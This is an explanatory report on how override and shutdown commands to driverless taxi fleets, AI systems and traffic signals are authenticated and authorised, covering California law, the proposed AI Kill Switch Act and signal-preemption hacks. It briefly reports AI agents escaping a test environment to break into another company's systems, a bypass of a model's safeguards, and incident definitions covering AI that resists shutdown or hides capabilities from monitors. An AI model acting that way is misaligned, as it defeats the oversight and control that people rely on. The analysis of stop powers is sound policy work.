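# Authenticating override commands sent to fleets of AI systems

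## What an override command to a fleet is and how it can fail

An override command is an order, such as to stop, leave or give way, that takes precedence over whatever an autonomous system is doing. Suppose a fire dispatcher orders 1,000 driverless taxis to keep away from a burning block for an hour. The dispatcher is the issuer, the taxis are the fleet, and the company that runs them is the operator. Similar roles appear when a railway stops its trains by radio, or when an authority wants to halt thousands of AI agents (AI models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks). The machines have to obey the right people quickly and ignore everyone else, and doing both is hard.

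Driverless taxis avoid many hazards using their own sensors, but not all. On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied taxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard, stopped, and reversed out with guidance from a Zoox employee, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. A dispatcher would have known about the fire before the taxi reached it. In a letter to developers that July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, some by driving straight into emergency scenes.

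### From the dispatcher to the taxi

Austin, Texas, already runs a system close to the dispatcher example. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a presentation to the city's transport commission, the city's dispatch software responds to an emergency by automatically emailing the companies that run driverless vehicles. The city expects them to keep their vehicles out of a 1,000-foot zone for one hour.

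The operator then has to judge whether the message is real, turn a location into an area on a map, and send that area to the vehicles. PERF, a US police research organisation, explains that this last step, called geofencing, programs the closed area into the vehicles' maps. Taxis outside the area plan other routes, and any taxi already inside has to find a way out.

On this route, the taxi never handles the dispatcher's message. It gets an instruction from its own operator, over a link the operator controls. The operator must therefore verify the dispatcher's identity, and the taxi must verify the operator's. Even if the taxi's check is perfect, an impostor who convinces the operator's staff will have the order delivered under the operator's genuine credentials. Staff can at least question the caller. Waymo, the largest of the operators in Austin, asks emergency responders who call its hotline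 to identify themselves and their agency, and its staff may also ask for proof of identity before releasing a vehicle for manual driving (*Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol*, 2025).

Seattle has planned a variant that requires less reading and retyping. *Seattle keeps emergency scenes clear by alerting smart vehicles of incidents*, from the city's transport department (SDOT), describes a pilot that takes locations from the 911 dispatch system and shares them in machine-readable form with any connected fleet. The feed carries information rather than orders, and each operator still decides what its vehicles do with it.

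In a direct broadcast, a transmitter sends a signal without going through the operator, and every machine in range that recognises the signal's form obeys. This is fast, and it works when the operator's office is unreachable. Poland's railways have such a signal for stopping trains in an emergency. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reported that the system had no authentication, so trains could not check who sent the signal. On a Saturday in August 2023, saboteurs used it to stop at least 20 trains near the city of Szczecin, and traffic stood still for hours. The following Tuesday, unauthorised stop signals halted 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters (2023).

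The failure in Poland came from the missing check, not from broadcasting itself, since a broadcast can carry proof of its sender. But each receiver must then check that proof alone, within moments, and cannot call the dispatcher back. If the command goes through the operator instead, a slow operator delays all 1,000 taxis, and an intruder in its control system can reach every one of them.

### What a valid signature proves

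Suppose the operator receives a message that closes a block for an hour, with the fire dispatcher's name typed at the bottom. Authenticating the message means establishing who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, and the typed name establishes neither.

One remedy is a shared secret key, a long random number that the dispatcher and the receiver both hold. The dispatcher's computer combines the message with the key to calculate a short code, then sends both the message and the code. The receiver repeats the calculation. If the two codes match, the sender held the key and the text is unchanged, since altering even one digit of the street number would produce a different code. However, anyone who can check a message this way can also forge one. That may be tolerable between one dispatcher and one operator, but if a broadcast goes to 1,000 taxis that all hold the same key, a thief who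 extracts the key from one parked taxi can command the other 999.

Digital signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. Only the dispatcher holds the private key, which makes signatures. Every taxi can hold the public key, because it can only check signatures and a thief who copies it can't use it to sign anything.

A taxi usually relies on a certificate to know that a public key belongs to the fire dispatcher. A certificate is a statement, signed by a body the taxi already trusts, that links the key to a holder or role and often to certain uses. The taxi then needs to store only that body's public key, not the keys of every dispatch centre in the country. If someone steals the dispatcher's private key, the same body can revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

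With all of this in place, a valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed a certain text, but not that the sender was entitled to give the order. If the order to avoid the burning block carries a genuine signature from the city's parks department, authentication succeeds, but the taxis should still refuse the order because the department has no authority over traffic at a fire. Establishing that a sender may give a particular order is a separate step, called authorisation. It also depends on the scope of the sender's authority, meaning the machines, area, actions and period it covers. A fire dispatcher who is allowed to close a block for an hour might not be allowed to send every taxi out of the city for a week, even with a valid signature. People have to set these limits before a certificate can carry them and software can enforce them.

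The emails in Austin do come from the city, but Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The 1,000 feet and the one hour are therefore what Bray called an "expectation". Better cryptography would make the city's emails harder to forge, but it would not make them legally binding.

A signature also doesn't show that an order is recent. Suppose the dispatcher signs the order at two o'clock and the fire is out by three. At nine that evening, someone sends an exact copy. The signature is still valid because the text is unchanged. This is called a replay. NIST's *replay attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as capturing transmitted authentication information and sending it again to produce an unauthorised effect. RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention*, part of a small open specification for robot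 commands, states that "a captured signed command is valid forever" without protection.

A replayed copy of an old command lacks freshness, which means that a command is recent and has not been used before. To make commands fresh, the sender includes a value that changes with each message, which engineers call a nonce. NIST lists a random value, a timestamp and a sequence number as examples. To check a timestamp, the receiver needs a roughly accurate clock, and to check a sequence number, it must keep a record of what has already arrived. The receiver can also send out a random value as a challenge for the issuer to sign, but this is impossible over a one-way broadcast. These protections are also easy to lose. The OPC Foundation's *Message replay*, part of a communication standard for industrial equipment, warns that switching off the timestamp and numbering fields in one type of message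 could allow replay, even though the standard lets senders sign those messages.

If the order closes the block "for one hour" and each taxi starts counting on receipt, the copy sent at nine closes it until ten, whereas a copy of an order that reads "until three o'clock" would have no effect by then. An expiry time alone does not stop copies sent before it passes. If the crew puts the fire out in twenty minutes and the dispatcher lifts the order, a copy sent within the original hour would close the block again unless the taxis keep a record of the orders they have already handled.

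### Four failures

The channel can fail in four ways.

The taxis can obey a forged order, as the Polish trains did, even though nobody entitled to command them sent it. A later section examines forged requests to traffic signals, which are the same kind of failure.

They can obey an old order again. The dispatcher did write it, but for a fire that is now out.

A person authorized to issue overrides can issue a wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. For example, a dispatcher might mistype an address and close the street outside a hospital, or close a street as a favour to a friend. Either order would pass the cryptographic checks, because the signature is valid, the order is fresh and the dispatcher has the authority to close streets. Those checks cannot establish whether there is a good reason for the order. Limits on an order's scope contain the damage, and requiring a second person's approval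 may prevent it.

A genuine order can also go unheeded, either because the receiver refuses it or because it arrives too late. Both happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, during a mass shooting downtown. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo taxi stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to find another way, emergency officials told a city hearing covered by The Austin Chronicle. Firefighters then found four or five more Waymo vehicles at a nearby junction with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police used hand signals for several minutes, through repeated traffic light cycles, but the vehicles moved only after responders contacted the company's remote staff.

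The city's message about the area had not worked either. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, council member Paige Ellis said Waymo took about half an hour to act on the dispatcher's instruction to stay clear. An emergency medical commander told the hearing that the eventual zone was much smaller than 1,000 feet. Waymo, however, said it placed initial zones as soon as it learned of an incident from the city and enlarged them as the scale became clear. Both accounts could be true if Ellis was counting the time until the larger zone was in place, but neither includes the times of the messages. If the half hour is right, the order took effect long after the ambulance had met the taxi.

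City officials said that the first blockage did not affect patient care, and Waymo has since said that its zones for major events match or exceed the city's request, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. None of the parties blamed a security check for the delay, so the case is good evidence of the consequences of a late order but does not show that authentication makes orders late.

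### Why stricter checks can delay genuine orders

Even so, checks against forgery, replay and misuse will probably sometimes stop or delay a genuine order. These problems come from the keys, clocks and people involved rather than the arithmetic, since a computer verifies a signature in a small fraction of a second.

If the taxis accept only certified issuers, they may reject a dispatcher from the next county who is covering for a call centre that has lost power, or one whose certificate expired last night without anyone noticing. A rule that rejects messages more than a few minutes old blocks the evening replay, but it also blocks a real order delayed by an overloaded mobile network, which is most likely in a large emergency. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes misuse harder but delays the order while someone finds the supervisor. A tight limit on area prevents a dispatcher from closing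 half the city, even when a fire has spread that far.

Looser checks reverse each of these effects. An operator that acts on any plausible email will respond quickly to impostors as well as to real issuers. The California statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives the operator two minutes to pass such an order to its fleet, so the operator has to check the issuer within that time. How strict the checks should be, which a later section discusses, also depends on the action ordered, since a taxi that wrongly avoids one block does less harm than one that wrongly stops on a motorway.

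### What changes when one order reaches a whole fleet

A forged order to a fleet reaches every vehicle at once, whereas a person impersonating a police officer at a junction can misdirect only the cars in front of them. This makes the forged order more damaging and more worth attempting. Some fleets are already larger than the one in the example. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026).

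Recovery is harder at that scale because few people are available to help the machines. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. If a forged order stranded 1,000 taxis and each needed individual help, every agent would have about 14 to assist, and no one would be left to attend to the rest of the fleet.

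A replay scales in the same way, since one recorded message may work on every taxi that lacks a freshness check. It can also split the fleet, because taxis that were out of contact when the dispatcher lifted the order will treat the block as closed while the others drive through it. Misuse scales too. A dispatcher who mistakenly types the wrong address can redirect a thousand vehicles, and there are no drivers in them to notice that nothing is burning.

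A genuine order may fail even if almost every taxi obeys it. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 taxis are near the fire, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the order. The chance that all 40 comply is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. At roughly one fire in three, at least one taxi would reject the order, and the crew would not know in advance which one. Real faults are often not independent, because the taxis run the same software and rely on the same operator. A bad update or a lapsed certificate could make all 1,000 reject the same order at once.

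## Settling who may give which order

Before a certificate can specify the limits of a dispatcher's authority, somebody has to decide which offices may order taxis out of an area, how large that area may be, and how long the order may last.

A California statute partly settles who may give which order for driverless vehicles. For AI systems, the US government has given one order under an export law, and a bill is before Congress. Neither the statute nor the bill sets out how the receiver should check who is giving the order.

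### California's emergency zones

Section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, allows an "emergency response official" to send the operator of a driverless fleet an "emergency geofencing message", an order to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. The operator must instruct its fleet within two minutes of receiving the message, but the statute sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave the area.

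The officials include, but are not limited to, emergency dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the final text of rules it adopted in April 2026, keeps this list and specifies that first responders include police, fire and emergency medical personnel. An open-ended list makes sense in a law because legislators can't foresee every agency that might have to run an emergency, but it is awkward for an operator's software, which needs a finite list. The section also does not limit officials to their own city or county. Other laws may do so, but on this wording alone a police officer in San Diego could close a block in Sacramento.

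The statute does separate some powers. Any emergency response official must be able to reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds, and the operator must be able to immobilise a vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. If a vehicle has an override that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give law enforcement and firefighters access to the override. The statute does not list ambulance crews for this access, although they count as first responders and can therefore close a street to the whole fleet.

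Officials may use "commonly available communication methods" and may identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. A small fire department can therefore take part with the equipment it already has, but an ordinary phone call or email provides little evidence of who sent it.

The statute's definition of the message covers its purpose and delivery but not its sender. The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 did specify the sender, tying the two-minute duty to a message "from an emergency response official". Under that wording, an operator has no duty to obey an impostor but breaks the law if it turns away a real dispatcher. Neither text includes a method for verifying who sent the message.

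The set-up period would be a natural time to sort this out. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the operator has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide all the information needed to send, receive and respond to them. The two sides could use that time to exchange keys, agree on a callback number, and record which area the official covers. But the statute does not require officials to prove anything during set-up, or to complete set-up before sending a message. If a dispatcher from a county that never signed up emails an order during a wildfire, the two-minute duty still appears to apply.

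Verification does not seem to have been a prominent concern when the California DMV wrote its rules. San Francisco's transport agency raised five issues in a comment letter prepared with the city's police and fire departments (SFMTA, 2025), but none was about checking the identity of someone who sends a closure order. The closest was about reliability. The draft required backup networks and continuous monitoring for the links between remote staff and vehicles, but nothing similar for the links that emergency responders use to reach those staff. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the definition of an emergency geofencing message was revised to match the statute, and does not mention the sender's identity in that explanation.

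The rules may still cover this problem indirectly. They require an operator's safety case, its structured argument that the vehicles are safe enough, to describe evidence of cybersecurity, which they define to include the protection of communications and remote assistance systems. The DMV could interpret this requirement as covering the inbox where closure orders arrive. But each operator would still choose how to check orders, so a dispatcher in a city with four fleets might have to learn four procedures.

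### The dispute over how long an order lasts

The two sides did disagree about how long an order should last. Under the California DMV's (2025) draft rules, an area stayed closed until the public agency that had issued the message authorised travel to resume. SFMTA objected that, under the statute, the official sets an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency and may extend it, and otherwise the order lapses automatically. It said that clearing each order would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time. It added that emergencies differ too much for one rule, because some involve several agencies and restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return to normal before all the responders have left.

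The California DMV agreed and changed the definition, so an avoidance area now lasts for the initial duration or for an extended one that the official specifies. Its public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the period more loosely, saying that vehicles must stay out "for the duration of the incident".

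San Francisco's argument was about workload, but the change also affects what an operator must authenticate. Under the draft, the operator would have had to verify both the message closing the street and the later one reopening it, and check that the same agency sent both. A forged closure could have lasted until somebody noticed, and a forged reopening could have sent taxis back towards the fire. Under the final rule, a forged closure ends by itself, but the impostor still chooses when, because section 38751 sets no maximum duration. The section sets no maximum area either. A request for more time needs the same check as the original order.

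The penalties encourage operators to comply when in doubt. The California DMV warns that it may restrict or suspend an operator's permit if vehicles violate a closure, but its announcement describes no penalty for acting on a hoax.

### A genuine order with disputed authority

In June 2026 the US government effectively shut down two AI models without a statute written for that purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses the episode to show that the technical ability to stop a system does not settle who may stop it.

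The AI company Anthropic had built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and at reasoning about biology and chemistry. It offered one version, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 9 June it released the other version, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 was the same model with added filters, called classifiers, that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

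Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both versions by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After training a classifier that blocked the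 bypass, the company restored access in stages and finished on 1 July.

In this account, nobody doubted that the directive was real. The parties disagreed about the authority and evidence behind it, which a digital signature could not have resolved. The directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Perez points out that an executive order on AI that the president had signed a week earlier did not provide a legal basis, since it did not establish who may halt a deployment and expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval before release.

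The episode also exposed a problem of scope. The directive applied to foreign nationals, but the company had no way to cut them off separately, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. An issuer who wants an order applied only to its intended targets has to know beforehand whether the receiver can distinguish them from everyone else.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors of a bill introduced six weeks later cited this episode as a reason for it. Rep. Ted Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917), would create a dedicated power instead.

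Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the orders through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their approval. A later section discusses requiring approval as a safeguard. Still, a single named issuer is much easier to recognise than California's open-ended list.

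The bill would cover a firm that offers an AI system to others if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the firm and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Firms that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary would update the definitions by rule every year.

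Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of incident would qualify. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

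Covered firms would have to be able to take four actions:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce outputs
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

In writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

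A firm that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records. It would also have to notify operators and users where feasible, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report the order to Congress.

The firm could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would fail. The firm could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Violations of the act would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of its emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

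The bill requires the department to check that the firm obeyed, but gives the firm no procedure for checking that the order came from the department. The department would discover a forgery when it received the required confirmation of a shutdown it had never ordered, but by then the system would be down. A firm would probably have time to make a phone call first, because it must act "as soon as practicable" and the penalties accrue by the day. The bill does not specify whom to call or what would count as proof. The Secretary's rules could fill this gap. Because there is only one issuer and few firms are large enough to qualify, the parties could exchange keys well before any emergency.

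The gap also affects the definition of an incident. Interference with a shutdown instruction counts as an incident only if the instruction is lawful. A system that ignores a genuine order may trigger the Secretary's emergency power, but the clause doesn't cover one that ignores a forged order. Applying the clause therefore requires a way to tell forged orders from genuine ones.

The bill also sets no end date for an order. Perez proposes that emergency orders to the companies running the infrastructure beneath AI systems expire after a short statutory period unless the agency shows a fresh need, a default San Francisco also wanted for closed streets. Perez also proposes that each order specify the conditions for resuming.

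Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June shutdown and to a breach that OpenAI disclosed in July. In the breach, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill probably would not have covered either incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Even if an agent that has escaped onto the internet is no longer in a test, an unreleased model is still not a system offered to third parties.

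The June case fits no better, because a demonstrated way around a model's safeguards, with no harm shown, does not clearly match any of the four kinds of incident. Fable 5 was also three days old when the directive arrived and had no revenue in the previous calendar year, so it would have met the revenue test only if the Secretary treated it as part of an older product.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which will give him more say over the agenda from January.

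### Stop powers in other AI rules

Few other AI rules give anyone a power like this. Perez examined forty instruments, including laws and executive measures from the United States, the European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He looked for any of three binding requirements: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity to halt. Only seven instruments had one, and only three of those provided for stopping a system in operation. The other four provided for other measures, such as suspending a service or revoking a customer's licence.

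The count of seven in forty depends partly on what Perez chose to include. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which address a narrow problem and contain no stop requirement. He excluded vehicle codes, and therefore California's section 38751, and he acknowledges that the survey is probably not exhaustive. His finding that binding stop powers are rare in AI law seems safe, but the count is not a precise measure of how rare they are.

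South Korea's law creates an emergency shutdown power but is vague about who may use it. The head of any central administrative agency may request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request may go to another agency, a provider or a user, who must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency, because no dedicated institution supports it. Requests would also be hard to authenticate, since every provider would need a way to recognise every agency head. Vietnam's law is clearer. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the competent state agencies may require a temporary suspension.

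The third is the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider (usually the company that developed the system) must build this in, and the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns the overseers.

EU and national authorities can force a product off the market, but no public authority may press a system's stop button. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its own use of it. Perez finds no provision in the act on who may order a running system to stop, what evidence would justify the order, or when operation may resume. The act also leaves "safe state" undefined. A taxi might reach one by pulling over, but on a narrow street beside a fire, a stopped taxi would be in the fire crew's way.

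An overseer in the deployer's own control room is not hard to authenticate, since the deployer hired that person and can control who enters the room. Authentication is harder when someone outside, such as a fire dispatcher or a regulator, wants the button pressed. That person would have to persuade the overseer, and Article 14 sets no test for whom the overseer should believe.

The duty to provide the button can also pass to a firm that is less able to stop the system, as Perez notes. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model.

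### What the incident record adds

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a coding scheme. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, and he resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had set in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

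In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing interrupted the system. Withdrawing it after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
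| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Among the cases where nothing stopped the system, Perez judged that in 632 it could have been stopped, but nobody had created the means or the authority to do so. 506 of these cases lacked a legal or institutional measure, and 126 lacked a technical one. This supports his view that stopping AI is mainly a problem of law.

Fleets look different. He classed a system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision. This category includes driverless cars and patrol robots. In 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems, the missing element was technical, and half of those 30 involved vehicles. This suggests that giving officials more authority over fleets would achieve little unless someone also built the means to carry out their orders.

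However, of the 120 agentic incidents in his totals, about 38 ended in a stop, and in 35 nobody had the means or authority to stop the system. This implies that in the other 47 or so, somebody could have stopped it but did not. One plausible reason, which the totals cannot confirm, is that people were unsure whose job it was.

These figures are rough. In about 80 per cent of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and one of his coding rules classed harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to be reported. His main coding questions did not cover forged or doubtful orders, so the data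 cannot show how often an impostor has stopped a system or how often doubts about an issuer have delayed a stop.

He recognises that spreading the authority to stop AI systems among more people gives an attacker more people to impersonate, and that a system that obeys anyone who seems plausible "can be commandeered as easily as halted". He therefore calls for both authentication and authorisation. The table shows how much the rules and orders described above would give a receiver to check a command against.

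| Rule or order | Issuer | Permitted order | Scope | Duration | Stated means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 38751, closing an area | Dispatchers, peace officers, first responders and unspecified others | Leave or avoid an area | An operator's whole driverless fleet; no maximum area | Set by the official, who may extend it; no maximum | None in the statute or in the definitions in the DMV rules |
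| California section 38751, by voice link | The same officials | Immobilise or move a vehicle | One vehicle | None stated | None in the statute |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | The AI system of a large firm, after a covered incident | No end date | None for the order; the firm confirms compliance and the department audits it |
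| June 2026 directive | US Commerce Department | Suspend access by foreign nationals | Two Anthropic models | No published term; full access returned on 1 July | Unknown, as the directive is unpublished |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer assigned by the deployer | Interrupt the system | One high-risk AI system | None stated | None in the stop requirement |

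## What forged requests to traffic signals show

Traffic signals were taking orders from emergency vehicles long before driverless taxis were. An approaching ambulance can ask a signal to turn green, which is called signal preemption. Depending on the system, the request relies on transmitters, sensors or satellite positioning, according to Khollam (2026), in *How Do Emergency Vehicles Get Traffic Lights To Turn Green?*

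The request goes to the signal's controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet. Before giving the ambulance a green light, the controller has to end the green for crossing traffic, show yellow, and hold everyone at red for a moment while the junction clears. These steps take time, so the controller has only seconds to accept or refuse the request if the green is to come in time to help the ambulance. That is too short for anyone to phone the crew.

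The signal is therefore a useful test case for override commands. Like a taxi near the burning block, it has to act on an outsider's request at once, and refusing a genuine request does harm. Researchers have also attacked signals on working streets and published the results. Cities are still extending the technology. Detroit began testing it for fire and ambulance vehicles in September 2026 (CBS News, *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through*, 2026). Emergency districts in Harris County, Texas, are upgrading 437 intersections under a 12-year partnership, so the equipment they choose may have to withstand attackers until 2038 (Baker, *Miovision, Harris County, TX, Emergency Service Districts to Upgrade 437 Intersections*, 2026).

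An attacker can manipulate a traffic signal by faking the sender of a message or by sending false information about the road. For example, a driver might imitate an ambulance's transmitter, or a car that is authorized to report its position might report a false one. Signatures and certificates can expose the fake ambulance, but they can't detect the false position, because the car's signature is genuine.

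### Requests with no proof of identity

In older infrared systems, a traffic light starts to change when a receiver on its pole detects a particular pattern of light from an emergency vehicle's transmitter. Schneier (2023), in *A Device to Turn Traffic Lights Green*, relays the story of a hacker who imitated one of these transmitters. The pattern is weak evidence of who sent it, since anyone who can reproduce it gets the green light.

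Checking only the pattern of light is practical because a fire engine from the next county can get a green light without being registered first. But it leaves the law as the main protection against impostors. Schneier points out that impersonating an emergency vehicle carries heavy penalties. Those penalties will deter only people who expect to be caught, and the pattern does not identify its sender. The damage is at least local, because the beam has to reach the receiver at each junction.

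Dutch buses and emergency vehicles have used a short-range radio system called KAR since 2005. The vehicle's on-board computer sends a message to the signal controller, which gives the vehicle priority. According to a city document, Gemeente Haarlem's *KAR (Korte Afstand Radio)*, the system costs much less to maintain than those that use loops buried in the asphalt and, unlike them, is not sensitive to its surroundings.

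On 2 October 2024, the security researcher Alwin Peppels told a conference in The Hague that outsiders could use the system too. He had changed a light from red to green remotely by imitating an emergency vehicle's transmitter, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack*. *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, from heise online, reported that the weakness could be exploited over long distances and at several junctions at once.

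Both outlets put the number of vulnerable lights in the tens of thousands, probably counting individual lights rather than junctions. *Uitwerking gezamenlijke voorzieningen Talking Traffic voor hulpdiensten*, a planning document from about 2021 by NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute, gives a total of about 5,500 signal installations in the country, and one installation typically runs all the lights at a junction.

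The official plan is to replace the vulnerable equipment by 2030. heise online, citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, presented this as a response to Peppels' findings, but the trade magazine Computable reported that the Netherlands had been replacing the equipment step by step since 2016. Computable described the new systems, known as Talking Traffic, as resistant to the latest methods of intrusion. The radio receivers are often in separate boxes, so they can be replaced without replacing the lights.

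Published figures give only a rough idea of progress and do not show how many vulnerable signals remain in late 2026. By about 2021, the Dutch had converted 800 of the 5,500 installations and had funding for another 1,000 to 2,000. Completing those would bring the total to between a third and a half. Converting a signal does not necessarily close the old channel. NIPV expected emergency services to need no other way to influence the lights once every important route in a region had new signals, which suggests that they need both systems until then. If the 2030 date holds, the radio system will have lasted 25 years. A later section describes railways that replace their equipment just as slowly.

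The new Dutch signals also report back to a vehicle whether they have granted its request for priority, according to DOVA's *Prioriteitsverlening voor openbaar vervoer via intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties (iVRIs)* (2023), a document on priority for public transport. An ambulance crew can therefore learn that a genuine request has failed while there is still time to slow down, rather than when the light stays red, as happens with a one-way signal.

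### Weak protection behind the signal

An attacker who can send instructions directly to a signal's controller doesn't need to imitate an ambulance. Ghena, Beyer and colleagues showed this in *Green Lights Forever* (2014), which they described as the first public security evaluation of a traffic system in use. A Michigan road agency let the University of Michigan team test its network of just under 100 signals, which were connected by radio because running cables across such a large area would have cost too much.

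The agency had not encrypted its radio links and had left the factory passwords on its devices. The controller accepted remote commands without authentication, including replayed copies of old ones. The controller could give different users different permissions, but the manufacturer shipped it with that feature switched off and the agency had left it off. Anyone who got onto the network at one point could send commands to every signal on it. With the agency's cooperation, the team used this access to change the lights at a real junction.

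Ghena and colleagues recommended encrypting the links, changing the passwords, blocking unnecessary traffic and keeping the devices' software up to date. They also wanted designers to assume that attackers are already on the network and make each device authenticate every command. Stealing one device should not let a thief read or forge the other devices' messages, as it would if 1,000 taxis shared one secret key. The controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security".

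That was twelve years ago, and the Michigan signals may have been secured since, but newer software can have similar weaknesses. In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) found 17 flaws in three open-source controllers, two of which had been tested on streets in Helsinki and Orlando. In the set-ups they tested, anyone who could reach the controller over the network could trigger four of these flaws without credentials. The effects included shutting down a controller and cutting the time allowed for a pedestrian crossing from ten seconds to five.

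One of the four faults matters for any system that has to obey a stop order. Stopping and restarting one controller could turn a light straight from green to red, without the yellow that warns drivers, and did so in all ten test runs. Authenticating the sender would not have fixed this, because the danger comes from how the controller carries out the command, even when an authorised engineer sends it. After the controller was changed to resume from the state it was in, the fault did not recur in ten further runs.

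Gao and Liu also tested a remedy for the missing permissions. They gave the traffic detectors an account that could report vehicles but could not command the controller. With this simple form of authorisation, the system rejected stop messages from that account and still accepted them from the authorised one, without burdening the genuine issuer.

The study ran the original software on test machines, not at a junction, and did not test the separate cabinet hardware that blocks conflicting greens. The account of the Orlando trial comes from a 2013 report. None of the three controllers it tested is the commercial one from the Michigan study, so the results cannot show whether manufacturers have improved since 2014. Seven of the 17 flaws also arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a fault, so part of the problem is poor software quality.

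### Genuine senders and false content

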